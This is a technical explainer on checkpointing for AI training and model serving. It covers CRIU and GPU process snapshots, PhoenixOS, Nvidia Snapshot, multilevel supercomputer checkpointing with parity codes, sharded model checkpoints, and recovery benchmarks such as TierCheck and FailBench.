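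The learning rate schedule typically raises the rate at the start of a run and then slowly lowers it. If the schedule restarts from the beginning, an almost finished model will soon get updates that are far too large. *COPUS* (2026) reports brief spikes in error when the learning rate jumped and Adam's averages took a few steps to catch up. Restarting the schedule would keep the rate wrong for much longer.

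A restart can be nearly exact when nothing is missing from the saved state. In *SOLAR* (2026), researchers disrupted a run by multiplying its learning rate by eight, then rolled it back, restoring all of the items above and the settings for low-precision arithmetic. The run then matched an undisturbed one to within 3 parts in 10 million and read exactly the same data.

### Restarting from layers saved at different times

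*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately gives up consistency by restarting from layers saved at different steps. A language model is a stack of layers, some of which change faster than others during training. LayerCheck adds up each layer's relative change per step and saves the layer, with its optimizer state, when the total since its last save reaches about 0.1%. It also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. After a failure, it combines the latest copy of each layer and continues from the step after the failure, without repeating earlier steps.

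The combined state breaks the rule for consistency. A layer saved at step 290 was updated using gradients that depended on the other layers at that time, but the restart may restore one of those layers from step 120. Sun and colleagues argue that training can absorb the mismatch because it keeps correcting errors in the weights. They build on *Fault Tolerance in Iterative-Convergent Machine Learning* (2018), which compares restoring only the lost part of a model with rolling back all of it. If a failure destroys a random fraction *p* of the weights, restoring only those leaves the model closer to its state before the failure, with an expected squared distance *p* times that of a full rollback.

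They also give a mathematical bound on the harm, but it provides little reassurance. It assumes a convex error function, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck, and neural networks don't have one. With Adam's usual settings, the limit of 1,000 steps lowers the bound by only about 20% compared with no limit. The bound also assumes a fixed number of failures, but longer runs have more.

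The experiments are more convincing. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 1 to 7 billion weights on a server with 8 chips. They interrupted the largest model three times, first when its saved layers were most out of date on average. Its final error was within 0.54% of an uninterrupted run's. They also interrupted each model once on each of two datasets. Every score on seven benchmarks stayed within one point of the uninterrupted result, some higher and some lower.

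LayerCheck's storage savings depend on how often the system it is compared with saves its full state. For the largest model, LayerCheck wrote 1,205 gigabytes, while a full save at every step wrote about 180,000, but few runs would save that often. When Sun and colleagues compare recovery times, they have the conventional systems save every 106 steps, which by their figures would write about 1,700 gigabytes. Compared with that schedule, LayerCheck writes about 30% less data and avoids redoing an average of 53 steps per failure.

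These results support mixing layers in fine-tuning, where weights change slowly and a restored layer is usually very close to its latest version. They are much weaker evidence for doing so when training a large model from scratch, where weights change faster and there may be hundreds of failures. Borrill is right that an update computed from mixed versions isn't a valid step of any standard optimizer, but what matters in practice is whether the final model is worse, and sometimes it is. In *CPR*, Maeng, Bharuka and colleagues (2020) trained recommendation models and restored only the machines that had failed. In one test, accuracy ended up far below that of a run without failures, and further training did not close the gap because the model had begun to overfit, or memorize its data. They kept the loss of accuracy to at most 0.017% by saving often enough to limit the lost updates.

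Mixed checkpoints make the most sense for crashes, when the alternative is to redo work. A drain has no need of them.

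## Saving a running process from the outside

Transparent checkpointing saves a running program's state from the outside, without changing its code. Cloud companies want this because they run their customers' programs and can't rewrite them. The method has long worked for ordinary programs, but it took much longer to work for those running on AI chips. Jobs that span many machines are still hard to checkpoint this way.

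### Freezing the processes

CRIU, the Linux tool described earlier, has to halt a program's process tree (the process and all its sub-processes) before making the final copy. Otherwise, according to CRIU's *Freezing the tree*, a process could open new files or start another process that the save would miss.

The usual way to halt a Linux process is to send it a stop signal, but programs can detect the signals that stop and resume them, and some react badly. In an example from the Linux kernel documentation's *Cgroup Freezer* page, a user runs one bash shell inside another, stops the inner one and then resumes it, and both shells exit. CRIU avoids these signals by halting each process through the interface that debuggers use.

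New processes can appear while CRIU is collecting the process tree. It makes several passes to find them, but it fails if they appear faster than it collects them, as Vagin explained in *dump* (2015), a proposed change to the tool. The change used the cgroup freezer, a Linux feature that halts a whole group of processes in a way they can't detect. CRIU freezes the group, attaches to each process, and then releases the freezer. The processes stay halted because CRIU is attached to them. By default, CRIU aborts if collecting the processes takes more than 10 seconds.

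### Copying the state out

Linux keeps records of each process's open files, registers and memory layout, and CRIU reads these directly. To get the contents of the memory, CRIU temporarily inserts what its developers call "parasite code" into the process.

1. At the instruction where the process halted, CRIU inserts a few bytes that request a new block of memory, and lets the process run only that request.
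2. CRIU copies the parasite code into the new block and runs it.
3. The parasite code feeds the process's memory into pipes, which are channels between processes, and CRIU empties the pipes into files.
4. CRIU removes the parasite code and puts the original bytes back.

Open network connections need more care because half of each connection is on another machine. TCP, the most common type, numbers the data it sends so that the receiver can detect anything missing or out of order. CRIU saves these numbers along with any data still waiting in the connection. According to CRIU's *TCP connection*, the tool also blocks incoming packets until the restore, because Linux would otherwise reply with a message that ends the connection. On restore, CRIU sets up its own end as already connected without contacting the other machine, so the only effect on the other machine is a delay. The restored program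 must have the same network address as before, and the other machine may close the connection if the delay is too long.

### Rebuilding the processes

To restore a program, CRIU turns itself into that program. It works out which processes shared which resources, then makes a copy of itself for each saved process. Each copy opens that process's files, creates its sockets (its ends of the network connections) and loads its saved memory.

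Each copy must then discard CRIU's own memory and move the program's memory to its original addresses. The code that does this can't be in the memory it is discarding, so CRIU places it at an address that neither CRIU nor the program uses. This code also restores the timers, which might go off too early if CRIU started them sooner.

Each process also needs its old identifier, the number Linux uses to refer to it, because a program may have stored that number, for example to signal a process it started earlier. Linux normally gives each new process the next number in sequence, and it used to have no way to request a particular one. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *CRIU and the PID dance* (2019) describes how CRIU worked around this. CRIU changed the record of the last number used to one below the number it wanted, then created a process and checked the result. If another program had taken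 the number first, CRIU abandoned the restore. A change to Linux that Reber proposed in *fork* (2019) lets CRIU request the number directly, although it still has to be free.

### Shortening the freeze

To avoid freezing a program with a lot of memory for a long time, CRIU can copy most of that memory while the program runs, as CRIU's *Memory changes tracking* describes. It has Linux make the program's memory read-only. The next time the program writes to a page (a small block of memory), the processor raises a fault, and Linux records the change and allows the write. CRIU copies all the memory in the first pass and only the changed pages in later ones. For the last pass, it freezes the program and copies the remaining changes with the rest of the program's state. The program can restart only from a save that includes this last pass, because the earlier passes leave out part of the state.

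Suppose a program uses 100 gigabytes of memory and changes 0.2 gigabytes a second, always in new places, and CRIU writes 2 gigabytes a second. A single save would freeze the program for 50 seconds. If CRIU instead copies memory in passes while the program runs, the first pass also takes 50 seconds, and the program changes 10 gigabytes in that time. The second pass copies those 10 gigabytes in 5 seconds, while another gigabyte changes. CRIU then freezes the program for half a second to copy that last gigabyte. Each pass leaves a tenth as much to copy as the one before, because the program changes memory a tenth as fast as CRIU writes it.

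Copying memory in passes doesn't help if the program changes its memory as fast as CRIU can copy it. Training is close to this case because every step updates every weight. Someone moving such a program to another machine can start it there immediately and fetch each page when the program first uses it. But *Combining pre-copy and post-copy migration*, a blog post on CRIU's development, warns that this method sometimes lengthens the interruption. It is also riskier because neither machine has the complete state until the transfer ends.

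### Two other places to save from

DMTCP, another checkpointing tool for Linux, works from inside the process. The user starts the program through DMTCP, which loads a library into each process. The library records the program's requests to the operating system and adds a thread that waits for commands from a central coordinator. When the coordinator sends a save command, this thread halts the rest of the process, reads any data still in transit on its network connections, and writes the memory to disk. Because every process has the library and the data in transit is saved too, DMTCP can save a consistent state of a job that runs on several machines. It doesn't require administrator rights. However, it can't save a program started without it, and a hostile program could disable the library because they share memory.

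A virtual-machine snapshot works from below the operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, called the guest. The software that runs it pauses the simulated processors and saves their registers, the guest's entire memory and the state of the simulated devices. It usually saves the disk at the same moment, whereas CRIU mostly saves a list of open files without their contents, so someone has to copy those separately. A snapshot needs no special handling for process identifiers or sockets, because the guest's memory already includes them. However, the process must have been running in a virtual machine from the start, and the snapshot includes everything else in the guest.

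### Why GPUs were the obstacle

Most AI models train and run on GPUs, chips with their own memory that take commands from a program on the computer's main processor, the CPU. The commands pass through the driver, the manufacturer's control software. Linux has no record of what is in the GPU's memory or which commands are still running. CRIU's *What cannot be checkpointed* explains that CRIU can't normally save a program that is using a hardware device, because the program may have loaded state into the device and there is no general way to retrieve it.

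Earlier systems worked around this by intercepting and logging every command to the GPU, then repeating them on restore. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, list several problems with this approach. It slows the program down throughout its run, not only during saves. Common AI software such as PyTorch comes with the GPU library built in, so users have to rebuild it before the checkpointing system can intercept its commands. Repeating the commands may also give slightly different results, because some GPU calculations depend on the order in which parallel operations finish.

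CRIUgpu avoids interception by using save functions that Nvidia and AMD have added to their drivers. CRIU calls them through plugins. On an Nvidia GPU, a save has four steps:

1. The driver blocks new GPU commands and waits for the running ones to finish.
2. CRIU halts the program's processes on the CPU.
3. The driver copies the GPU's state into the computer's ordinary memory and releases the GPU.
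4. CRIU saves the program as it would any other.

To restore the program, CRIU rebuilds the processes, then the driver copies the state back to the GPU and unblocks the commands. The AMD plugin works similarly but writes the GPU's state straight to files.

With Nvidia GPUs, the driver can't block commands from a process that is already frozen, so CRIUgpu attaches to the processes without using the cgroup freezer. It still has to halt the CPU side, because some programs restart GPU tasks that stop responding. Stoyanov and colleagues cite Ollama, a program for running language models, as an example.

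They measured saves and restores of several models during training:

| Model (number of weights) | GPUs | Checkpoint size | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 1 A100 | 9.9 GB | 12.8 s | 8.3 s |
| GPT-2 Small | 2 A100 | 20.5 GB | 26.5 s | 17.2 s |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 A100 | 41.0 GB | 55.1 s | 35.1 s |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 1 H100 | 60.1 GB | 88.8 s | 43.4 s |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 1 H100 | 55.9 GB | 77.4 s | 38.8 s |

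Training stops for almost the whole save because the driver blocks the GPU at the start. This wastes little time in a small job that rarely fails. If save times keep growing in proportion to the number of GPUs, a machine with eight H100s would need about ten minutes to save Llama 3.1. Eight-GPU jobs at Meta averaged 47.7 days between failures. By Young's rule, such a job should save about every 20 hours and would lose 1.7% of its time to saving and redoing work. A ten-minute save is a more serious problem if the machine's owner is about to take it back.

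The checkpoints are also much bigger than necessary. At 12 bytes per weight, GPT-2 Small needs about 1.5 gigabytes to resume training, but CRIUgpu saves nearly seven times as much. With four GPUs, it saves about 28 times the required amount, because each GPU has its own copy of the model and CRIUgpu saves all four.

CRIUgpu can restore a checkpoint only on the same number of GPUs, of the same type and in the same order. A checkpoint from four A100s won't load on a machine with eight. When Stoyanov and colleagues wrote their paper, the Nvidia driver's save function also didn't work with the NCCL communication library, and CRIUgpu could save only programs running on a single machine.

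### Saving while the GPU keeps working

PhoenixOS, which Huang, Wei and colleagues (2024) first presented as *PARALLELGPUOS*, saves GPU memory while the program keeps running. CRIU can do this for ordinary memory because the processor flags each change, but GPUs have no such feature. PhoenixOS therefore has to work out in advance what each GPU command will change.

A GPU program runs as a long series of short routines, each of which typically uses only a few of the program's buffers, or blocks of GPU memory. PhoenixOS intercepts each routine before it starts. Many routines come from Nvidia's libraries, and the documentation lists which buffers each routine reads and writes. For every other routine, PhoenixOS compares the inputs with the addresses of all the buffers. If an input matches a buffer's address, PhoenixOS assumes the routine may change that buffer.

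During a save, PhoenixOS checks whether the next routine may change an unsaved buffer. If so, it first copies the buffer on the GPU and saves from the copy. The finished checkpoint therefore shows the program's state at the moment the save began, even though the program kept running.

Moving a program to another machine requires its latest state, so PhoenixOS instead lets the routines keep running during the copy, tracks which buffers they change, and resends those during a short final halt. If a training run changes too many buffers for this to be quick, PhoenixOS stops sending routines to the old GPU, records them, and runs them on the new machine.

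The predictions could be wrong if a routine finds an address inside a buffer instead of receiving it as an input. PhoenixOS guards against this by running a modified version of each undocumented routine during a save, with a check before every write to memory. If a write lands outside the predicted buffers, the response depends on the type of save:

- When moving a program, PhoenixOS sends the affected buffer again.
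- In an ordinary save, the old contents are gone, so PhoenixOS discards the checkpoint and starts again. If the same routine causes trouble once more, it can halt the program for the save.

Huang and colleagues examined 162 undocumented routines by hand and found that all used only the buffers in their inputs. No checks failed in their applications. This is good evidence that the predictions work for common AI software, but it also means the recovery procedure was never tested on real programs.

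PhoenixOS reduced the interruption when moving a running Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights from 7.9 seconds to 0.4 seconds. When saves were frequent, programs did 1.3 to 3.6 times as much work under PhoenixOS as under a system that halts them for each save. Huang and colleagues built that comparison system from a published Microsoft design because they found no open-source one that worked on their GPUs. Each of their test programs ran on a single GPU.

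### Restoring a model server in seconds

Starting a large language model on a server can take minutes, because the server has to load the weights and prepare the GPU routines. In November 2026, Nvidia introduced Snapshot, an open-source tool that saves a server once it is ready and starts further copies from the checkpoint. Nvidia (2026) reports restores in 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, 8 to 36 times faster than a normal start. Saving took between 15 seconds and 5.5 minutes, and in every test saving and restoring together took less time than a normal start. The largest checkpoints were 1 terabyte, spread over eight GPUs. The times don't include finding a machine or loading the program's files onto it.

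Snapshot uses CRIU and the driver's save function, as CRIUgpu does, but CRIU's restores were originally too slow for this purpose. In *NVIDIA Dynamo Snapshot*, Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026) describe how they sped up an earlier version. Standard CRIU took 119 seconds to restore a checkpoint of about 139 gigabytes, and reading many parts at once cut this to 15 seconds. They also shrank the checkpoints. A model server reserves most of its spare GPU memory for requests, and this memory contains nothing useful before the first request arrives. Releasing it before the save reduced one small model's checkpoint from about 200 gigabytes to about 6.

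Snapshot isn't fully transparent, because the server has to take part in the save. In the version Nvidia described in May, the server loads the model and then, before connecting to any other machine, creates a file to signal that it is ready. It then checks repeatedly for a second file. The restored copy resumes during these checks, finds the second file and opens its connections. If the server connected before the save, the checkpoint would include connections tied to the old network address, but the restored copy would have a new one.

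A Snapshot checkpoint can be restored only on a machine with the same GPU model and driver. Nvidia's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, the documentation for the earlier version, lists saves across several machines as work in progress.

### Limits that these tools share

A program may select code at startup to suit the processor it is running on, so a restored copy can fail on a different one. CRIU can check beforehand that the new processor supports the same instructions. GPU checkpoints are even less portable, and one may become useless if the program's owner replaces the GPUs or updates the driver during a long pause.

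Connections to other machines are the least reliable part of a restore, because CRIU can't pause the other machine or undo what it has done since the checkpoint. DMTCP can handle connections within a job because it saves both ends, but connections to outside services have the same problem.

A tool that saves a process from the outside also has no information about what the program is doing. It can't distinguish a model's weights from scratch memory, so it saves both, which is one reason the checkpoints are so large. It may halt the program halfway through a purchase or just after a fault has corrupted its data, and the restored program will continue from that state.

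An operator also cannot easily correct a program between the save and the restore. According to Nvidia's documentation, a restored server keeps its old settings even if the operator supplies new ones, because the old settings are already in its memory. Anyone who pauses a program to fix its code usually needs a checkpoint that the corrected version can load, so a copy of the old version's memory taken from outside is unsuitable.

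### Freezing a program without its cooperation

An operator with administrator rights can halt an ordinary program without any support from the program, and halting is much faster than saving. In CRIUgpu's tests, blocking the GPU took about a quarter of a second for GPT-2 Small and half a second for GPT-2 XL. The operator can then leave the program frozen while deciding what to do. But a frozen program still occupies the machine's memory, and a power cut would destroy it. Saving the program frees the machine and allows a later restart.

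The save can fail even when the freeze works. CRIU can't save a process that already has a debugger attached, and one process can attach itself to another as a debugger. A program could therefore block the save, by accident or on purpose, by doing this or by using an unsupported device. On Nvidia GPUs, CRIUgpu waits 10 seconds by default for running commands to finish. If they don't, it cancels the save and tries to return the program to its original state, so the program keeps running. An operator who needs the program to stop should have a hard kill ready, since that doesn't depend on a successful save.

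A program paused by the cgroup freezer can't detect the pause while it is frozen, but it may find out afterward from the clock or broken connections. Freezing the program doesn't stop anything it has already started elsewhere, such as a job on another machine. For an AI agent, the operator may also need to save the files and tools the agent was working with.

The checkpoint itself needs protection, because it contains everything that was in the program's memory, including any passwords.

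These tools can halt the processes on each machine in a training run on thousands of GPUs, but they don't yet offer an established way to save the whole run. Operators depend on the training program to save its own state.

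## Saving from inside the program, from supercomputers to model training

A program that saves its own state can choose what to keep. A weather simulation, for example, may need to save only the temperature, pressure and wind at each point of its grid, because it can recompute everything else. This approach, called application-level checkpointing, usually produces smaller checkpoints than a copy taken from outside the program, and they can often be restarted on different hardware. But someone has to write the saving code, and a restart goes wrong if that code leaves out something the program needs. Large training runs save themselves this way, and many of their methods come from supercomputing.

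### Libraries for supercomputers

*Extending the OpenCHK Model with Advanced Checkpoint Features* (2020) highlights three libraries that can save checkpoints to several kinds of storage: SCR (Scalable Checkpoint/Restart), FTI (Fault Tolerance Interface) and VeloC (Very Low Overhead Checkpointing).

A program that uses FTI specifies which data the library should protect. In an example from the European supercomputing organization PRACE (2021), the program lists its arrays at the start, checks whether it is restarting and, if so, recovers them. It then calls FTI's save function every 100 steps. VeloC works in much the same way. With SCR, the program writes its own checkpoint files. It gets the location for the files from SCR and signals when they are complete, and SCR then makes any extra copies.

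All three libraries reduce the use of shared storage, the large file system that serves a whole cluster. Its speed has a fixed limit, however many machines write to it. Moody, Bronevetsky and colleagues (2010), in *Detailed Modeling, Design, and Evaluation of a Scalable Multi-level Checkpointing System*, found that shared storage on Coastal, a cluster at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, leveled off near 10 gigabytes a second once 64 machines were writing. The total speed of local storage keeps growing with the number of machines, because each adds its own. With 992 machines, saves to local memory reached about 10,000 gigabytes a second, or about 1,000 with protection against the loss of a machine. A physics simulation on 1,024 machines took 1,051 seconds to save 2.14 terabytes to shared storage, and 4.5 seconds to save the same data in memory with protection.

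### Several levels of protection

A copy in a machine's own memory is lost if the machine fails. Multilevel checkpointing therefore combines frequent, cheap copies with rarer ones that survive worse failures:

| Where the copy is | What it survives | Extra storage in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's own memory or disk | A crash of the program | None |
| Also on a partner machine | Loss of machines, unless two partners fail together | 100% |
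| Parity data across a group of 8 | Loss of one machine in each group | 14% |
| Reed–Solomon code across a group of 8 | Loss of any four machines in each group | 100% |
| Shared storage | Loss of the whole cluster | None |

The French computing center CINES (2014) lists FTI's four levels as a local copy, a partner copy, a Reed–Solomon code and shared storage. SCR offers local copies, partner copies and parity. By default, SCR keeps checkpoints in memory and protects them with parity in groups of eight.

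Moody and colleagues examined 871 runs of the physics simulation on three clusters to see which checkpoint level each failure required. Of 191 failures, 31% needed only the local copy, and 54% needed a partner copy or parity, usually because a power supply or network card had disabled one machine. Recovering from the other 28 failures (15%) required shared storage, and in 22 of them the fault was in the shared storage itself. The job often still had a good checkpoint in the cluster but couldn't write it to shared storage before its time on the machines ended.

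The rule for the best interval works for each level separately, counting only the failures that need that level. On Coastal, the simulation failed 24 times in 2.83 million machine-hours, or once every 115 hours for a job on 1,024 machines. A job of that size that saved only to shared storage should save every 8.2 hours, and would lose 7.1% of its time to saving and redoing work. But the copies inside the cluster were enough to recover from 20 of the 24 failures. With two levels, the job should save inside the cluster every 35 minutes and to shared storage every 20 hours. It would then lose 3.3% of its time, 0.4% at the cluster level and 2.9% at the shared-storage level. Twenty-four failures are a small sample, but the result fits the finding of Moody and colleagues that multilevel checkpointing halves the load on shared storage.

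Writing to shared storage in the background reduces the loss further. *VELOC* (Nicolae, Moody and colleagues, 2021) describes a run on the whole of Summit, then one of the largest supercomputers. The program stopped only while VeloC copied its state into local memory, at up to 224 terabytes a second, and the later transfer to shared storage barely slowed it. Background transfers can slow a program more than this because they compete with it for the network and processors. Nicolae and colleagues suggest giving the transfers low priority, or predicting when the program will leave those resources idle.

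### How parity rebuilds a lost copy

Parity data lets a group of machines rebuild one lost checkpoint without keeping a full second copy of any checkpoint. It is computed with exclusive or (XOR), an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If *P* is the XOR of *x* and *y*, then the XOR of *P* and *y* is *x*, so any one of the three can be computed from the other two.

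SCR's *XOR*, a page of the library's documentation, describes how to spread the parity over a group. With three machines, each checkpoint has two pieces, and each machine stores the parity of one piece from each of the other two:

| Machine | First piece | Second piece | Parity stored here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1011 | 0010 | 0011 (B's first piece and C's first) |
| B | 0110 | 1100 | 1010 (A's first piece and C's second) |
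| C | 0101 | 0001 | 1110 (A's second piece and B's second) |

Suppose machine B fails. XORing A's parity, 0011, with C's first piece, 0101, gives 0110, which was B's first piece. XORing C's parity, 1110, with A's second piece, 0010, gives 1100, which was B's second piece. A replacement machine can load both pieces, and the group can then recompute B's parity.

In a group of *N* machines, each checkpoint has *N* − 1 pieces and the parity takes up as much space as one piece, so a group of eight needs one seventh, or 14%, more storage. If two machines in a group fail together, the group can't rebuild either checkpoint. SCR therefore always puts processes that are likely to fail together in different groups, such as those on pairs of Coastal machines that shared a power supply.

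A Reed–Solomon code protects against more losses than XOR but takes much longer to compute. *FTI*, by Bautista-Gomez, Komatitsch and colleagues, describes a version of FTI in which a group of eight machines computes eight coded files from its eight checkpoints. Any eight of these 16 files are enough to rebuild the rest. Each machine holds one checkpoint and one coded file, so the group survives the loss of any four machines. FTI computes the code in the background on a spare processor core. An earthquake simulation on 1,152 GPUs ran about 8% slower with frequent saves than with none.

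### What a model checkpoint contains

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes per weight in the checkpoint of a model trained with the Adam optimizer. For a model with 13 billion weights, that makes 182 gigabytes:

| Part | Bytes per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Working weights, in a 16-bit format | 2 | 26 GB |
| Full-precision weights | 4 | 52 GB |
| Average gradient | 4 | 52 GB |
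| Average squared gradient | 4 | 52 GB |

*Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives about the same figure, 180 gigabytes, for a Llama 2 model of this size. The working weights are a rounded copy of the full-precision ones, so a program could leave them out of the checkpoint and recreate them on loading. Epoch AI's estimate of 12 bytes per weight corresponds to this smaller checkpoint. The position in the training data, the random-number state and the learning rate schedule usually add little to the checkpoint's size.

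Running the finished model requires only the 26 gigabytes of working weights. The other six sevenths of the checkpoint let training resume as if it had never been interrupted.

### Saving in shards

Each chip saves only the part of the model it holds, called a shard, because collecting the whole model in one place would be slow. If 64 chips split the 182 gigabytes evenly, each saves 2.8 gigabytes.

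Several replicas may hold the same data, so the chips first have to coordinate which one saves each piece. In the training of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 models, only the lowest-numbered chip with a given piece saved it, according to *Cosmos 3* (2026). Making this plan takes time, but the plan rarely changes between saves. In a PyTorch test on 432 chips, reusing the plan and the description of the files from one save to the next cut the pause from 18.5 seconds to 5.5.

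TierCheck implements the two-stage save with marker files to guard against incomplete checkpoints. Each chip uploads its shard and then a marker, and a coordinator publishes a final marker once it has found those from all the chips.

### Writing in the background

A background save pauses training only while it copies data to ordinary memory. *MegaScale* (2024) describes a system for training on more than 10,000 GPUs in which this copy takes several seconds.

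Two changes can shorten the pause considerably. The first is to copy GPU data into pinned memory, which the operating system cannot move. Data copied into ordinary memory often has to go through an intermediate buffer, and in PyTorch's tests, avoiding this step with pinned memory halved the copying time. The second is to save from a separate process instead of a background thread. Most training programs are written in Python, which normally runs only one thread of a program at a time, so a thread that is busy saving can delay the thread that sends work to the GPUs. Together, the two changes cut the pause in PyTorch from 5.5 seconds to 1.5.

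With a save every 30 minutes, switching from blocking to background saves shortened training by 4% for the smaller Cosmos 3 model and 9% for the larger one. The larger figure implies that each blocking save stopped training for about three minutes. Andersen and colleagues found that background saves every 1,000 steps slowed none of their models by more than 1.3%. If a write is still running when the next save is due, the program can wait for it to finish or skip the new save. Skipping keeps training at full speed but leaves a longer gap between checkpoints.

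### Copies in other machines' memory

In 2023, a research system called GEMINI applied supercomputing's partner copies to model training. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) describes how GEMINI stores checkpoints in the training machines' ordinary memory, places the copies so that a failure is unlikely to destroy all of them, and times the transfers to avoid slowing training. Han and colleagues add that it sends the data in pieces of about 32 megabytes, small enough to transfer while the network is briefly idle.

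Google used a similar method to train Gemini, an unrelated AI model with the same name. According to *Gemini* (2023), the company kept redundant copies of the model's state in memory and, after an unplanned hardware failure, recovered directly from an intact copy. Recovery was substantially faster than for Google's earlier PaLM models, even though Gemini's training used many more chips.

Checkpoint copies kept in memory take up a lot of space. *FFTrainer* reports needing 19% as much memory as GEMINI for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, because it leaves out state that other chips already hold. Another system, REFT, uses parity, much as SCR does.

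These copies are also easy to lose. Wang and colleagues point out that cluster software such as Kubernetes clears a program's memory when it preempts or moves the program. A run that pauses and gives up its machines therefore needs a checkpoint on disk or in shared storage, however many copies it has in memory.

### Saving only after a fault or a warning

In just-in-time checkpointing, a run can skip most routine saves and save its state after a failure instead. When one chip fails, the chips holding the same slice of the model in other replicas may still have everything that was on it. They can save that state, and the job loses at most the step in progress. But many runs reduce memory use by dividing the optimizer state among the replicas. Each part then exists on only one chip, and is lost if that chip fails unless the run has made a copy.

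If a warning comes before a failure, the chip can save its own state. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) tested this with a simulated warning. Saving 205 megabytes of state per chip took about 0.9 seconds, most of which went to reserving memory for the copy. Saving 2.5 to 2.7 gigabytes per chip took about 10 seconds. Many failures come without warning, so a run that relies on this method still needs occasional ordinary checkpoints.

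### Loading onto a different number of chips

After a failure or a pause, the same number of chips may not be available. A checkpoint taken from outside the program generally needs the same hardware, but a training program can divide its saved state among a different number of chips.

Suppose four chips each save 2,000 rows of an 8,000-row matrix, and the run restarts on five chips, which need 1,600 rows each. The second chip needs rows 1,601 to 3,200. If the checkpoint records which rows each file contains, that chip can read the last 400 rows of the first file and the first 1,200 of the second. *ByteCheckpoint* uses one such format for several training programs and types of storage. On average, it loaded checkpoints into new layouts 3.88 times as fast as the systems its developers compared it with.

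AutoHet, a system by Wang and colleagues, saves each layer separately, so chips that take over some of a lost chip's layers need only the files for those layers. It records where each file is, reads what it can from the training machines, and downloads only the missing files from cloud storage. It recovered 4.38 times as fast as a system that downloaded everything when the remaining machines held a complete checkpoint, and 1.49 times as fast when part of the checkpoint was missing.

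### TierCheck: a different copy for each kind of failure

TierCheck applies multilevel checkpointing to language models. It keeps one copy in a machine's own memory in case software crashes, one in a neighboring machine's memory in case a machine fails, and one in remote storage in case a whole rack fails. The neighbor is in the same rack, where copying is faster, so a rack failure destroys both memory copies.

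A full checkpoint at every step would be far too large, so TierCheck normally saves one every 50 steps and a compressed copy of the gradients at each step in between. For large blocks of weights, it keeps only about the largest 1% of the gradient values. After a failure, the system finds the latest full checkpoint that every chip can recover, loads it and repeats the optimizer's updates with the saved gradients. Because the gradients don't have to be computed again, replaying 100 steps for a model with 20 billion weights took 16.6 seconds, compared with 239.3 seconds to retrain them. TierCheck deletes old copies from memory only after a newer full checkpoint has reached remote storage from every machine.

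Han and colleagues tested the system on 16 A800 GPUs in four machines. Saving at every step slowed the training of models with 40 billion weights by 10.7–15.1%. With a 20-billion-weight model, recovery took:

| Failure | Loading | Replaying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software crash | 4.5 s | 4.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Loss of a machine | 9.6 s | 8.8 s | 18.4 s |
| Loss of the rack | 18.4 s | 5.5 s | 23.9 s |

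These times exclude detecting the failure and restarting the program. The remote storage was also unusually fast, with twice the bandwidth of the network between the training machines. Wang and colleagues say the training network usually has about ten times the bandwidth of remote storage, so memory copies would normally save more time than they did here.

Han and colleagues report that GEMINI took 33.3 seconds in every case, but the comparison is unfair to it. GEMINI's code isn't public, so they wrote their own version, which moved its copies to shared storage after a failure and loaded them from there. This removes the main benefit of keeping the copies in memory.

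A more serious concern is that the replay may not closely match the lost training. Han and colleagues mention only minor numerical differences, but discarding about 99% of the gradient values in large blocks is a much bigger change. With Adam's usual settings, the running average of a weight's gradient shrinks by 10% at each step when its gradient is zero. If the gradient never reaches the top 1% during 50 replayed steps, the average falls to about 0.5% of its value in the full checkpoint, and the weight misses most of the movement it should have made.

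Training can probably tolerate this if failures are rare. In the one test of the final model, failures came about every 3,000 steps, and the error ended slightly lower than it did without failures. But the model had only 124 million weights, and replay supplied at most 100 of every 3,000 steps, so a large run with frequent failures would be a harder test.

### FailBench: the same failures for every method

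Developers usually test a checkpointing system on the kind of training it was designed for. FailBench instead runs eight recovery methods on seven ways of dividing training among chips. Aljbab and Barrak used eight V100 GPUs in two machines and killed one process, two at once, or three in succession. The table gives results for a small image classifier with 205 megabytes of state, when every chip had a full copy of the model:

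| Method | Slowdown while running | Time to restore the state | Work redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk, every 100 steps | 0.48% | 155 ms | 50 steps |
| Disk in the background, every 100 steps | 1.19% | 300 ms | 50 steps |
| Partner's memory, every 100 steps | 3.78% | 17 ms | 50 steps |
| Two partners' memory, every 100 steps | 6.75% | 17 ms | 50 steps |
| Partner's memory, every step | 372% | 17 ms | 0.5 steps |
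| Only after a warning | 0% | 900 ms | almost none |

Saving to disk slowed training so little because only one chip had to write, while the other seven kept working. Copying to memory required all eight chips to stop and exchange data. The test version also lacked GEMINI's method of sending data when the network is idle, so its 3.78% slowdown is weak evidence of how much GEMINI itself would slow training.

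The 17-millisecond figure was calculated by dividing 205 megabytes by the speed of the link to the GPU. In a separate measurement, the transfer took 20.5 milliseconds and loading from disk took 340. In most of the tests, the job never started restoring anything, because the surviving processes waited ten minutes for the dead one and then shut down. Aljbab and Barrak directly observed training recover or continue in only 10 of the 133 workable combinations of training method, recovery method and failure, and estimated the recovery time for the rest.

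Even if the estimates are right, the faster restore has almost no benefit here. Memory copies save 138 milliseconds per failure but slow training by an extra 3.3%, so they finish the job sooner only if failures come less than 4.2 seconds apart. Reconnecting the processes takes an estimated 2 to 10 seconds with either method. A shorter time limit for detecting the failure would help far more. When Aljbab and Barrak lowered the limit from 600 seconds to 30, the job detected the failure in 30 seconds.

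Copying to memory slowed training by 3.7% to 176%, depending on how the training was divided. The differences came mostly from the size of the state and the speed of the steps. In the worst case, a save took 5.6 seconds and the 100 steps between saves took only 3.3 seconds. Another arrangement had a similar save time but much slower steps, so its slowdown was 14%. No real job of this size should save every 3.3 seconds. Meta measured 47.7 days between failures for eight-chip jobs. At that rate, the best interval between saves would be almost two hours, and the loss from saving and redoing work would be under 0.2%.

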